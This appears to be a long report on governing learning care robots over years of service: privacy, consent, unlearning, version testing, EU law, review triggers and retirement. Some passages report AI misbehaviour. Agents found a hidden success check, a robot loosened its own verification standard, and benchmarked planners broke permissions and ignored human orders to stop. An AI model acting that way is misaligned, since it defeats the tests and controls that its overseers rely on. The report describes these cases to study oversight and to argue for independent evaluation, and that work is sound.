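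Andriella and colleagues argue that the main privacy harm comes from what a robot infers. One trip to the bathroom at night reveals little, but a year of them may reveal an illness the user has told no one about. Because the AgiBot memory keeps the original images, a picture taken in the first year could reveal something new in the eighth.

People may also become less guarded. In *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, some participants were confused or uncomfortable when the robot arrived but grew used to it and kept talking to it. *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner* cites a 12-week study of 25 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, whose trust and willingness to disclose personal matters increased. The robot can also reveal private information, for instance by reminding the woman aloud about her heart tablets while a neighbour is in the room.

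Andriella and colleagues argue that long use mainly changes the form the risks take. More time does not make every risk worse, because the seriousness of a breach depends on how sensitive the information is. Revealing a user's dementia diagnosis in the first week could hurt her more than revealing eight years of her tea preferences.

### Consent that ages

When the robot arrives, the woman agrees to a camera and a microphone. Andriella and colleagues observe that people often consent to kinds of recording without knowing what the software will infer from them. An update can let the software infer more from recordings it already has. If a new version can estimate her mood from old videos, her original consent hardly covers that, and the maker should ask her again.

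Visitors may never have been asked whether they agree to be recorded. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that robots show when a camera or microphone is active and announce changes with both light and speech, so that people with poor sight or hearing can follow. A visiting grandson would then know that the robot is filming, but his only way to refuse may be to leave. Deleting his images later is also awkward, because the robot would need to store a description of his face to find them all. If he visits on Sunday afternoons, the household could avoid this by deleting everything recorded then.

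The man who takes over the flat can consent to what the robot records about him, but he cannot consent on behalf of the woman whose data it still holds. If he asked who used to visit her, the robot could answer accurately. Andriella and colleagues also warn that reusing one person's model applies assumptions about that person to someone else. The robot should start with an empty user model for him, whether hers is kept or deleted.

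Consent is hardest to renew when the user's capacity to consent declines. In the Pepper study, van Maris and colleagues had someone monitor this capacity in participants at one retirement village. At the other, they used a cognitive test and excluded the data of two people who scored below 15 out of 30. They took these precautions for a four-week study, whereas the care robot stays for years and the woman's memory begins to fail in the fifth year.

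English law, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, judges capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, so a single test would not settle what she can still decide. She may know that she does not want a camera in the bathroom long after she can no longer judge whether the maker should train other robots on her recordings. It would help to ask her in the first year what she would want later, and to ask again each year while she can take part. If the camera frightens her in the sixth year, her earlier agreement is a poor reason to leave it on.

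Her daughter may have to make some of these decisions, but she has her own interest in them, because the recordings reassure her when she can't visit.

### How pictures from inside homes reached social media

Even willing users may not know who will look at the recordings. *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet. How did screenshots end up on Facebook?* (Eileen Guo, *MIT Technology Review*, 2022) describes images that robot vacuum cleaners took inside homes in 2020. The maker, iRobot, had sent them to Scale AI, a company that pays people around the world to label pictures for machine learning. Workers in Venezuela posted some of the images in closed social media groups. The magazine obtained 15 screenshots, including one of a woman on a toilet and one of a child lying on a hallway floor.

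iRobot confirmed that its robots had captured the images. It said that they were modified development models, which it had never sold, and that the paid testers and employees who used them had signed agreements to send video back for training. Several testers later told the magazine that they felt misled about how the company would handle their data.

The pictures leaked during the ordinary work of preparing training data, without anyone breaking into a robot. A maker that uses home recordings to train updates for its fleet may need similar work for years, and each year of stored video adds to what one careless worker could post.

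### Deleting a record and removing its influence

Suppose the maker sets the default time for a morning reminder to eight o'clock, the average of the waking times in five homes: six, eight, eight, nine and nine. The woman who gets up at six asks the maker to delete her data. The maker erases her record, but the robots' default still reflects her habits until the maker recalculates the average from the other four homes, which gives half past eight.

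A robot's maker can remove one person's data from an average exactly, by subtracting it. A neural network has no comparable shortcut, because each training step starts from weights that earlier steps changed. One person's data therefore affects how the network learns from everyone whose data comes later.

The surest way to remove a user's data from a trained network is to train the network again without it. For a large robot model this takes a lot of computation, especially if people ask for deletion every week. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduce the computation by dividing the training data into separate parts, training one model on each part and combining the models' answers. If 1,000 homes are split into 20 groups, deleting one home means retraining only the model that learned from its group of 50. However, each model learns from less data,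 which can make it less accurate.

Other methods train the finished network to do badly on the data it should forget, while trying to preserve its other abilities. These methods need less computation, but it is hard to verify that the information is gone. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models trained this way. With methods designed to preserve other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of what they were supposed to have forgotten. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a common way to make a model smaller, the figure rose to 83%. Makers may compress networks in this way to run them on a robot's own computer. Robot models may also keep knowledge that they no longer show, like the tasks that Liu and colleagues' model quickly relearned.

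Rollback also makes it harder to remove the woman's influence from the robot. A maker that stores monthly versions of the robot also stores weights trained on her data. If it removes her influence from the current version and later restores an older one, the influence returns. The maker would have to remove it from the stored versions too, or delete them and lose some of its ability to reverse bad changes.

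The maker can avoid much of this by keeping the user's data out of shared weights. The robot could store what it learns about her in readable notes, or in a small separate network that serves only her, and the maker could then delete either one entirely. With notes, someone who deletes a video may still leave behind a written summary of it. The AgiBot memory links its descriptions to the images they came from, which would make leftover summaries easier to find.

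### What is worth remembering

A robot that forgot everything each night would protect the woman's privacy but be of little use to her. In the AgiBot test, one user asked where his jacket was, and the robot found it on a chair in the pantry and showed him a picture. Someone whose memory is failing might need that kind of help every day. A long record could also show that she has slowed down over three years, which a doctor who sees her twice a year might miss.

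The evidence that personalisation helps people is mixed. In *Robot education peers in a situated primary school study*, Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017) placed robots in two classrooms with 59 children aged seven and eight. For two weeks the children practised times tables and learned about the Stone Age by sorting pictures with a robot on a touchscreen. One robot used the children's names, spoke informally and adjusted to their movements and performance, while the other did not. Both classes learned, but the children with the personalised robot learned more about the Stone Age, which was new to them. Each robot was used in only one class, so differences between the classes could explain part of the result. The study also cannot show whether remembering the children mattered more than being friendly.

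*Social Robots in Applied Settings* found no difference between adaptive and non-adaptive robot tutors in higher education. Students who took part scored above the course average on the exam, but they had volunteered and may already have been more motivated.

Two weeks is also short enough for novelty to affect the results. *The robot that stayed* describes a nine-week school trial in which children played with a robot less as they got used to it. In *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults' Acceptance of Robot Companions*, Rebola and Malle (2021) surveyed 19 people three times over six months with a robotic pet. Participants' depression and loneliness were low at the start and did not fall further. The study did not test personalisation, so it cannot show whether a pet that remembered them would have done better.

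People may also value a robot partly for its memory. *Robots that Evolve with Us* suggests that a robot with a stored family history might one day be handed down like a grandmother's wedding ring. Such a robot could also reveal to heirs what its previous owner said about them.

Andriella and colleagues treat selective forgetting as a useful function that should operate throughout a robot's life. One way to do this is to give older observations less weight. If the weight halves every 90 days, a year-old observation counts for about 6% as much as a new one. The robot would then detect fairly soon that the woman had started getting up at eight. This weighting changes only what the robot acts on, so the maker would still have to delete the old recordings to protect her privacy.

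A robot can safely let its records of a user's habits fade, but it would be dangerous to lose a penicillin allergy that she mentioned once in the first year. Somebody has to decide which facts must never fade. Those facts could probably fit on a page that her daughter can read and correct, and the robot would not need to keep years of video to retain them.

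## How a changed robot should be tested and when it should be reviewed

The daughter can correct a page of stored facts, but she cannot tell from it whether the robot has become more dangerous since delivery. Someone has to test the robot for that and decide which results call for a review. A review is a fresh assessment of whether the robot may keep operating as it is, with limits, after a rollback, or not at all. The material on how to do this comes from statistics, proposals for testing, a European research project and the law. The only sizeable experiment used simulated robots that did not learn.

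### Comparing every version with the baseline

If the maker accepts any update whose safety score is no more than 1% below that of the version it replaces, every update could pass while the robot steadily gets worse. After 50 updates that each lower the score by 1%, about 60% of the original score is left. This would take almost 17 years with three fleet updates a year, but a robot that rewrites its own notes every week could lose as much in less than one year.

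A second rule, that no version may score more than 5% below the baseline, would stop this decline at the sixth update (0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94).

Comparing the current version with the baseline also makes a slow decline easier to detect. If an update lowers the robot's pass rate on safety tests from 95% to 94%, testers need about 8,200 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. After eleven losses of this size, the pass rate is about 85%, and testers need only about 140 trials each of the current version and the baseline to detect the drop from 95%.

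The maker still has to compare each version with the last one. If earlier updates have raised the score from 90% to 97% and a new one drops it to 91%, the robot is still better than its baseline but much worse than it was before the update. Comparing successive versions also narrows down which update caused a drop.

The tests will change over eight years. When the man who has had a stroke takes over the flat, testers should add trials with somebody who walks slowly, for which the baseline has no results. Zhou and colleagues describe two solutions. Testers can rerun the earlier versions on the enlarged set of tests, or they can keep an "anchor" subset of tests fixed and compare versions only on that subset. The first solution requires the maker to keep the baseline, and a robot that can run it, in working order for years.

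Zhou and colleagues point out that comparing well with the baseline is not enough if the baseline was unsafe, so the robot must also meet a minimum standard. They want testers to assess the whole system, including its sensors, motors, monitors and backup controls. For an eight-year-old robot, that means testing one with eight years of wear. The newest software may be unsafe on a robot with worn brakes even if it is safe on a new one in the maker's laboratory.

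### What a clean record proves

Imagine that testers run 3,000 independent trials of a new version and see no harmful event. If the true rate of harm were 1 in 1,000, they would still have a 5% chance of this result (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence they can therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. In general, after n trials without harm, the highest rate that remains plausible is

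$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A care robot that does 20 errands a day does 7,300 a year. If it caused harm on 1 errand in 1,000, it would do so about seven times a year, even though it had passed its test perfectly. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 trials. At five minutes each, these would take one robot almost three years of working day and night, and the maker would have replaced that version long before the test ended.

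The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run 100 trials in each of 30 flats, and the danger comes from something that differs between flats, such as a loose rug, they effectively have closer to 30 trials than 3,000. They can then conclude only that no more than about 10% of flats are dangerous.

Risks add up over successive versions too. Suppose testers can show that the probability of a physical violation in round k of the robot's learning is at most $\delta_k$. By a standard result that Zhou and colleagues apply, the union bound, the probability of at least one violation in K rounds is then no more than

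$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_K.$$

If each of 24 updates has a 1% limit on the probability of harm, the probability over the robot's whole life is guaranteed only to be at most 24%. To keep the total below 1%, the average limit per update must be about 0.04%. The updates need not be independent, but each limit must still hold after the robot has changed, and testers can't establish that with estimates from an outdated model. Zhou and colleagues also count harm during trials of updates that the maker later rejects, because those trials can hurt people too.

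Repeating every test after each update could exceed any budget, and some of the tests are dangerous. Zhou and colleagues suggest selective reassessment, in which engineers identify the assumptions an update has broken, reuse the evidence that is still valid and run new trials to replace the rest. If a new wording for the tablet reminder is stored in a text file, engineers can safely assume that the brakes don't need another test. If the maker retrained a shared network to produce the wording, engineers would first have to show that the robot's movements had not changed, because training on one task can worsen performance on another.

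### Keeping the test out of the robot's reach

The robot's own verification step, Ver, is part of the procedure that improves the robot, so Zhou and colleagues also want an evaluator outside the robot's reach. This evaluator, E, consists of a set of tasks and a scoring rule.

Internal checks typically establish that an update runs, fixes the problem it was meant to fix, and leaves the robot able to do its earlier tasks. The care robot could pass all three checks after dropping the second reminder, because the program runs, the woman stops complaining, and the robot still fetches her glasses. An independent evaluator would catch the mistake only if the tests included a resident who forgets her tablets.

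The difference matters more when Ver itself can change. If the robot loosens its own standard, more updates pass, and the robot looks better by that standard. Zhou and colleagues therefore want evaluators to let the old and new versions of Ver each select updates and then compare the resulting robots on E. They also separate accepting an update, which makes it the starting point for later learning, from releasing it, which permits the robot to use it around people under stated conditions. A maker might accept an update in the laboratory and release it only for homes without stairs.

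*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which agents got information about objects from files that a physical robot could not have read, and found a hidden success check within a single session. The paper recommends that a checker judge success using facts the robot cannot observe, and that testers never accept the model's own claim of success as proof. Testers should also report how many times they repeated each task and how uncertain the result is. They should report how much help the robot received as well, because a robot that needed someone to put a cup back after every attempt has not shown that it can manage alone.

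Even a well-hidden test becomes less reliable the more often engineers use it to choose updates. Suppose they try 20 candidate updates, none of them any safer than the current version, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the engineers keep whatever passes, they fit the robot to the test, even though they have never seen the questions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a concealed audit to deal with this, in which evaluators test frozen versions on cases that nobody used in development and return no feedback to the updates under assessment.

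That rule is hard to follow strictly when the robot is in somebody's home. If the audit finds that the robot now ignores missed tablets, someone has to tell the maker, and the maker will then train the robot to pass that test. The evaluators would have to replace that test in the final audit with a new one, which makes independent evaluation a continuing cost.

Zhou and colleagues' definition requires E to be independent of the robot, but not necessarily of the company that makes it. A maker could use its own laboratory, as long as the improvement procedure had no access to it. That protects against a robot that learns to satisfy its own checker, but not against a manager who is in a hurry to release the update.

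### Testing whether people keep control

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people can still govern a robot while it carries out a task, whereas most robot tests measure whether it completes the task. In one example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug hidden by another object. It can open a cabinet to look for the mug but needs a supervisor's approval first. One planner opens the cabinet without asking, while another asks and waits 1.2 seconds for approval before opening it. Both find the mug and complete the task, so both get full marks on an ordinary test.

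The experiment used 125 scenarios in a household simulator, 25 for each of five problems: forbidden actions, deteriorating sensors or other conditions, recovery from faults, upgrades, and human orders to stop or change course. In the upgrade scenarios, the researchers changed a software version or its permissions, or withdrew a function, during a task. The care robot might face the same situation if an update withdrew its permission to open the medicine cabinet while it was on its way there.

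Qin and colleagues compared four planners. The first imitates SayCan, an earlier system that picks the actions it is most likely to carry out successfully. The second is designed only for task success, the third writes its own control programs, and the fourth is the second with added checks on permissions, versions and changed conditions.

| Planner | Tasks completed, all scenarios | Upgrades detected | Permission violations after an upgrade | Human orders obeyed |
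|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan-style | 89.6% | 68% | 28% | 0% |
| Task success only | 89.6% | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Writes its own programs | 88.0% | 40% | 47% | 40% |
| Task success with added checks | 69.6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The first three planners had almost the same task success, but they differed considerably in how often they broke the rules after an upgrade. The planner with added checks completed about a fifth fewer tasks. Some of that loss is desirable, since a robot that obeys an order to stop leaves its task unfinished. The planner also detected every upgrade but scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plan to the new permissions.

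The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers gave that planner a component for nearly every problem in the test. They also develop this kind of robot software in the same research programme as the benchmark. Qin and colleagues wrote the permission tables that define right and wrong, and recommend that independent experts check them. Two of the other planners are simplified imitations of published systems.

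Some scores are also misleading on their own. Planners that ignored every human order received a perfect mark for "override integrity", and all four scored almost 100% on recovery although they completed fewer than half of the recovery tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the recovery scenarios were too easy on this measure. A maker could report only the good scores, so a reviewer needs all of them, not just the average.

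None of these robots learned. The researchers made each change themselves, at a definite moment. The care robot, by contrast, stopped giving its second reminder without any change in its version number. Testers could still run the same scenarios every year on a saved copy of a learning robot, to see whether it still asks before opening the cabinet and stops when told to.

### Checking a change before the robot uses it

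RoboSAPIENS, a European research project, is trying to build the test into the robot. *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations* (Larsen, Ali and colleagues, 2024) starts from an established design called MAPE-K, in which the robot monitors its surroundings, analyses what has changed, plans a response and executes it, using shared knowledge throughout. RoboSAPIENS adds a step called "Legitimate" between planning and execution, in which the system checks whether the robot can still do its work safely if it adopts the plan.

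One use case is a robot that takes apart old laptops. When a screw will not turn, the robot works out why and plans a change, such as a different tool or more force. It tries the plan in a simulation before touching the laptop. Other changes may require real experiments. An autonomous ship may have to sail a zigzag course to learn how it now handles. This is safe only with enough clear water around the ship.

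The Legitimate step relies on assumptions that may be false, because sensor readings may not match the real situation. Larsen and colleagues therefore add a separate trustworthiness checker between the adaptation software and the robot. It applies simple rules to every change and requires evidence that the earlier checks took place. The two stages protect against different mistakes. The earlier checks might approve a faster route to the kitchen because it is safe in an empty corridor, and the trustworthiness checker could block the change because the woman's walking frame is in the way.

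The 2024 paper mostly describes what the project will do. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes the project as still in its early phase. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) evaluates one component on two industrial cases, one from the service-robot company PAL Robotics. In this component, a digital twin, which is a computer model that runs alongside the robot, checks for unfamiliar situations that are likely to arise soon and signals the robot to start planning an adaptation. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) reports that the project has access to four self-adaptive robots. These papers show progress on components, but they do not yet show that a complete system stays safe through years of changes.

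A check before each change catches only the faults its tests can detect. *UAMTERS* (2026) addresses this with mutation analysis, in which engineers plant faults in the software and count how many the tests find. If they plant 40 faults and the tests find 30, a quarter of such faults would have reached the robot. Engineers could use the same method on the care robot by making a test version skip the second reminder and seeing whether any test detects it.

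An increase in missed doses would probably go unnoticed in testing unless somebody had made it a requirement that the resident not miss more doses and had simulated a forgetful resident. Simulating a stiff screw is much easier than simulating how a person will respond to a robot over five years.

### What EU machinery law requires

Larsen and colleagues read the older EU machinery directive as forbidding any robot with a learned element in its control system, which they consider too strict. Its replacement, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), commonly called the Machinery Regulation, deals openly with machines that have "self-evolving behaviour". It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* (2025). (Some summaries give 14 January, the date before a correction.)

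The regulation may not cover the care robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. Before sale, a maker should settle with the authorities whether a robot that fetches tablets is a household appliance. The exclusion is less likely to apply to the same robot in a nursing home.

For machines it does cover, the maker's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an intended result of the machine's learning. The control system must then satisfy several conditions:

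- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and space.
- People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
- The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed, and the log of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload.
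- Where software performs a safety function, the system must keep data on its safety decisions for one year.

These conditions come close to van de Poel's reversibility and accountability, and they let the maker permit learning within limits it set beforehand. But the maker keeps the logs only to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the robot conforms to the regulation. The daughter has no right under the regulation to read them. The one-year retention period is also short for harm that develops slowly. The care robot dropped the second reminder in its first year, and the daughter found the full pillbox in the fifth. By then the maker could have deleted the safety data from the month when the reminder was dropped. The maker might never have recorded that data, since the duty covers decisions by safety software and a pill reminder may not count as a safety function.

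A safety function serves a protective measure whose failure could increase a risk. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) requires third-party assessment where a self-evolving system uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. Makers of some other risky machines may declare conformity themselves if they fully apply suitable standards, but draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirm that this option is not available for the category with learned safety functions. A notified body therefore has to assess the care robot's learning system if it learns when to stop for a person in its path, but this rule does not require an outside assessment if the robot learns only when to speak.

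The regulation also narrowly defines a "substantial modification", and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) advises that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risks. A change qualifies only if it is made after sale, the maker did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also make new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures for stability or mechanical strength.

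Dropping a tablet reminder would hardly ever meet that last condition, because adding a guard or strengthening the arm would not help. A maker could also argue that it foresaw the change because it planned for the robot to learn from complaints. The definition does not make clear whether planning for a robot to learn counts as planning everything it learns, and the European Commission's guidance does not yet resolve this. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had made four chapters available provisionally by November 2026. One covers the log of software versions, but the drafting group had not fully agreed on its text about AI in safety functions. The guidance will not be legally binding.

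### Changes that the maker plans in advance

The EU's AI Act has its own definition of substantial modification for high-risk AI systems. A change counts if the provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider then needs a new assessment. Changes a learning system makes after sale do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

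This definition is wider than the one for machinery, since it does not depend on guards or mechanical strength. Like the notified bodies' exception for medical devices, it leaves room for learning within a range that the maker has validated, such as reminder times between six and ten. A maker would find it harder to argue that "the robot will adapt to its user" describes a predetermined change, because nobody can assess a change that broad.

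The Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents, and it limits certificates from notified bodies to four or five years, depending on the type of system. These duties do not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Whether the care robot counts as high-risk depends on its purpose and on which product laws apply to it.

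In 2022, the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, retraining, performance tests and how updates reach users. The device must stay within its intended use, and the maker should not release a change that fails the tests in the plan.

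The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, and it distinguishes changes to every device from local changes for one hospital or patient. The second kind resembles what the care robot does in the flat. If its maker sold it as a medical device for managing medication, the plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Invented entry for the care robot |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | The robot may learn the time and wording of reminders, but not how many it gives |
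| Protocol | It tries a change for 30 days and compares missed doses with the 90 days before |
| Condition for keeping the change | Missed doses have not risen, and no dose of a heart medicine has gone unreported |
| If the change fails | The robot returns to the earlier setting and notifies the maker |

This plan would have caught the omitted reminder early, because the maker had to decide in advance which harm to measure. But at two doses a day, the trial period would cover only 60 doses, and if she normally misses one in 50, she might easily miss none by luck. Comparing each setting only with the months before it would also miss a slow rise in missed doses, so each setting should be compared with the first year's results as well.

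### Harmful changes that these rules can miss

If the woman no longer looks for her own glasses, she has become dependent on the robot, but the robot is doing what its maker planned and documented. It has not created a new mechanical hazard, nobody has been injured, and its performance has probably improved. So none of the legal definitions of a substantial modification seems to apply.

The robot that offers only music has a similar effect. What it learned stayed within its permitted choices, yet she may grow weaker from lack of walking without any event that a maker would report. A provider that monitors a high-risk system carefully might notice either problem, but only if it had decided to measure what she can do without the robot.

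The rules also focus on changes to the product. When the man moves into the flat, the robot's software does not change. If the maker approved the robot for "older people living alone", he may even fall within its stated purpose. The robot also stays the same when people come to regard its recordings of visitors as an intrusion, and a change in moral opinion does not by itself invalidate a safety certificate.

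Machinery law goes some way beyond physical injury. The European Union's text requires makers to reduce the operator's psychological stress. It also says that self-evolving machines should, where relevant, communicate what they are going to do and why in a way people can understand. A robot that says it is going to the kitchen to fetch the tablets meets this duty. The duty does not obviously extend to announcing that the robot has learned something new about its user and will now behave differently, which is the transparency about change that van de Poel wants.

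### What should trigger a review

Reviews therefore need more triggers than the law provides. In the table, "law" means that a legal rule requires some action in at least some cases, and "literature" means that researchers have argued for the check or provided its basis. The thresholds for the care robot are all inferred, as starting points that a maker and a regulator would have to adjust with experience.

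| Trigger | When the care robot gets a review | Where the trigger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Every year, even if nothing seems wrong | Law in part: notified-body certificates under the AI Act expire. The yearly check of each robot is inferred |
| Unplanned change | At once, if it affects safety or the robot's purpose | Law: substantial modification |
| Cumulative change | Any safety score is 5% below the baseline, or the robot has had ten updates since its last review | Inferred from the arithmetic of small losses; Zhou and colleagues supply the fixed tests |
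| Incident | After any injury, near miss or clear rise in movements that the safety controls block | Law for serious incidents; literature for near misses and blocked movements |
| New user or role | Before the robot works for the new person or takes on the new task | Law for a changed purpose; literature on reusing one person's model for another; inferred for a new resident with the same stated needs |
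| Changed needs or growing dependence | The resident's health changes markedly, or she can no longer do something she managed alone a year ago | Literature: Andriella and colleagues on loss of autonomy. The yearly comparison is inferred |
| Changed standards | A law or professional code changes, or several visitors object to the same practice | Literature: van Lier and colleagues, Van Der Weij and colleagues |
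| Lost ability to explain or reverse | Nobody can say why an important habit changed, or a practice rollback fails | Law in part: the duty to keep machines correctable. Literature: van de Poel |

The last trigger is easy to overlook because the robot may be working perfectly. If the maker has lost the stored versions, the family will find out only when they need one. A technician could restore an old version on a test robot once a year to check that it still runs.

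Too many reviews would also be a problem, because they take staff time. A maker with 10,000 robots would need about twelve full-time staff just to give each robot a two-hour review every year. Automatic tests could do much of the checking and send unusual results to a person, but somebody would still have to visit the woman to see whether she can still find her glasses. A carer who already knows her might do this best, if the carer has no reason to play down bad results. The maker's staff know the software better, but they do have such a reason.

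The robot can often keep working while people review it. They could first suspend its learning and keep it on its present version, so that it gets no worse and she still has help in the morning. If the present version is itself dangerous, they could take away only the task concerned and have a person bring the tablets. Zhou and colleagues are stricter about exploratory learning, requiring the robot to stop experimenting if no available trial can continue safely under the current assumptions.

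### How the three views would set the triggers

Those who want a robot's behaviour settled before use would do most of the work before each release. They would compare every new version with the baseline and allow almost no loss, since they have little to gain from learning in the home. They would treat any habit the robot acquired outside its tested range as a fault, even if the woman liked it. They would still need new users and changed needs to trigger a review, because a fixed robot can stop suiting a person whose memory is failing, and they could not expect her to report it.

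People who accept learning under human correction would use the whole table. They could tolerate larger changes between reviews, but only while somebody could explain and undo the changes, so they would treat a failed practice rollback as seriously as an injury. They would have most difficulty deciding who has the authority to act on a result. If the daughter can request a review but the maker can decline it, the triggers protect her mother only when the maker agrees to the review.

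Supporters of continued norm learning would object to treating every departure from the baseline as a loss. A robot that stops filming visitors after the first complaint has departed from its approved behaviour, probably for the better. They would compare the robot's behaviour with what residents, visitors and carers accept now, and keep a fixed baseline only for physical safety and a few moral limits. But a score that changes with people's opinions is not enough by itself to distinguish learning from drift, and the robot cannot be left to decide which has occurred, because it would be judging its new norms by those same norms. This view therefore depends more than the others on an outside panel, whose members would have to judge the changed behaviour without knowing whether the robot or its maker had chosen it.

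## When a learning robot should be retired and what its users are owed

A review can end with a decision to retire the robot. Retirement permanently ends a robot's service in its role and includes deciding what happens to its data and learned models. Several milder measures come first.

| Measure | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Worn or broken parts | What the robot has learned, and its role |
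| Reset | The robot loses its memory and learned habits | Its body and role |
| Rollback | The robot returns to an earlier stored version | Its body and role |
| Narrower role | The robot loses some tasks or permissions | Its other tasks |
| Retirement | Its service in the role ends for good | Its body, data and models, until someone deals with each of them |

Resetting a robot can be enough to avoid retiring it, even after its owner dies. Kamino, Šabanović and Jung (2024), in *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, interviewed a man who had inherited his mother's aibo, the current version of Sony's robot dog. He looked like her, so the robot mistook him for her and kept coming up to him every day. He and his wife found this hard to watch, so they erased its memory and kept the robot.

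The hypothetical care robot also stays in service when the man takes over the flat. But its work for the woman has ended, so somebody should make the same decisions about her data as they would if the robot had been retired.

### Grounds for retirement

The case for each ground rests mostly on argument, and only the loss of a maker's support has well-documented real examples.

The clearest reason to retire a learning robot is that it causes harm nobody can correct. Suppose a technician rolls back a care robot's software because the robot skips tablet reminders, and the fault returns after the next update. If she needs 90 days to see whether a correction has worked, three failed corrections expose the resident to about nine months of missed doses. The maker should therefore decide beforehand how many corrections it will attempt. If the resident also relies on the robot to alert someone when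 he falls, that is a good reason to have a person take over the tablets and keep the robot for its other tasks. This doesn't work if the fault affects every task, for example if the robot misjudges how close it is to people. A shortage of carers doesn't make such a robot safe, though keeping it for a few weeks with a carer present may still be better than leaving the resident alone.

A robot that has hurt nobody may still have to be retired if people can no longer assess its behaviour. For example, the maker may have lost the baseline test records, and nobody can explain why the robot now waits outside the bedroom for ten minutes every morning. This may be harmless, but the robot can acquire new habits, so missing records matter more than they would for an old food mixer. It still seems wasteful to scrap a useful machine for that reason, so the maker should first stop the robot's learning,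 test it again and treat the tested version as the new baseline. If nobody can do that, I think the robot should be retired, because its clean record so far is weak evidence of what it will do next.

In the eighth year the maker might close or stop supporting the model. The robot would then get no security updates, and nobody would test it or keep its stored versions. The end of the maker's support is a ground for retirement only if nobody competent takes over these duties. After Sony stopped repairing its original AIBO in 2014, another company kept many of the robots working. Whoever took over a robot that can open the medicine cabinet would have to keep it secure, test it and keep its stored versions, as well as repair it. Some robots could continue offline with fixed behaviour, if their makers had designed them to work that way.

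A robot's role can stop being justified even while the robot performs it perfectly. If the man recovers well from his stroke, a robot that fetches everything may slow his recovery by sparing him the walk to the kitchen. But he may prefer to be waited on, and an adult who understands that choice is entitled to make it. The argument for retirement is stronger when the arrangement burdens other people, for instance if the care service uses the robot to justify never sending anyone. Ending the role doesn't require removing the robot. Scimex's *When retired robots become part of the family* describes families who kept Luka, a reading robot for children, on display after its job was done, in one case with a hand-drawn name tag. A care robot could stay in the same way with its cameras and learning switched off.

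The user may also want the robot gone. He should not have to give a reason, any more than he would for dismissing a carer. If his family worry that he will regret the decision, they can switch the robot off at once and wait a week before anyone removes it or erases its memory. If they worry that he will be less safe, they should look for different help rather than leave a camera running in the home of someone who has refused it. For a person who has lost the capacity to decide, persistent fear of the robot should have much the same effect as a refusal. In a nursing home, one resident's refusal should stop the robot from serving or recording her, but it can keep working for the others.

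### What people see when a robot shuts down

Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, tested how people react when a robot switches off. Forty students, 20 women and 20 men, each spent about two minutes sorting screws by size while an industrial robot arm on the table leaned and nodded as if following their work. The researchers chose an arm with no human features, controlled it remotely, and told the students it was collecting data to learn the task. They then asked each student to press the power switch "to prevent overheating".

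For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, which is how robots usually shut down. For the other half, the arm first folded slowly into itself. The researchers interviewed the students and asked them to rate the robot.

| | Motors cut out at once | Arm folds up first |
|---|---|---|
| Students who described the shutdown in negative terms, such as "dying" | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Students who wanted a different movement, or none | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
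| Average rating for likeability | 3.49 | 3.84 |
| Average rating for animacy (how alive it seemed) | 2.68 | 3.09 |
| Average rating for intelligence | 3.05 | 3.61 |

The difference in wording is large for such a small sample. The difference in likeability is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.055 in a two-sided test on the published averages. Several students who had seen the arm drop suggested, unprompted, that it should lower itself slowly or fold up.

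The students had known the arm for two minutes, it had learned nothing about them, and somebody could switch it on again afterwards. Oberlender and Erel interviewed them straight away, so the experiment can't show how long the feeling lasted. It supports a gentle shutdown every night, but the same movement could cause problems when the shutdown is permanent. Most students who saw the arm fold up thought it was going to sleep or returning to its place, and a woman with a failing memory might wait for a sleeping robot to wake up. The folding arm also seemed more alive, which may not make it easier to part with.

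### A few days' notice for Moxie's families

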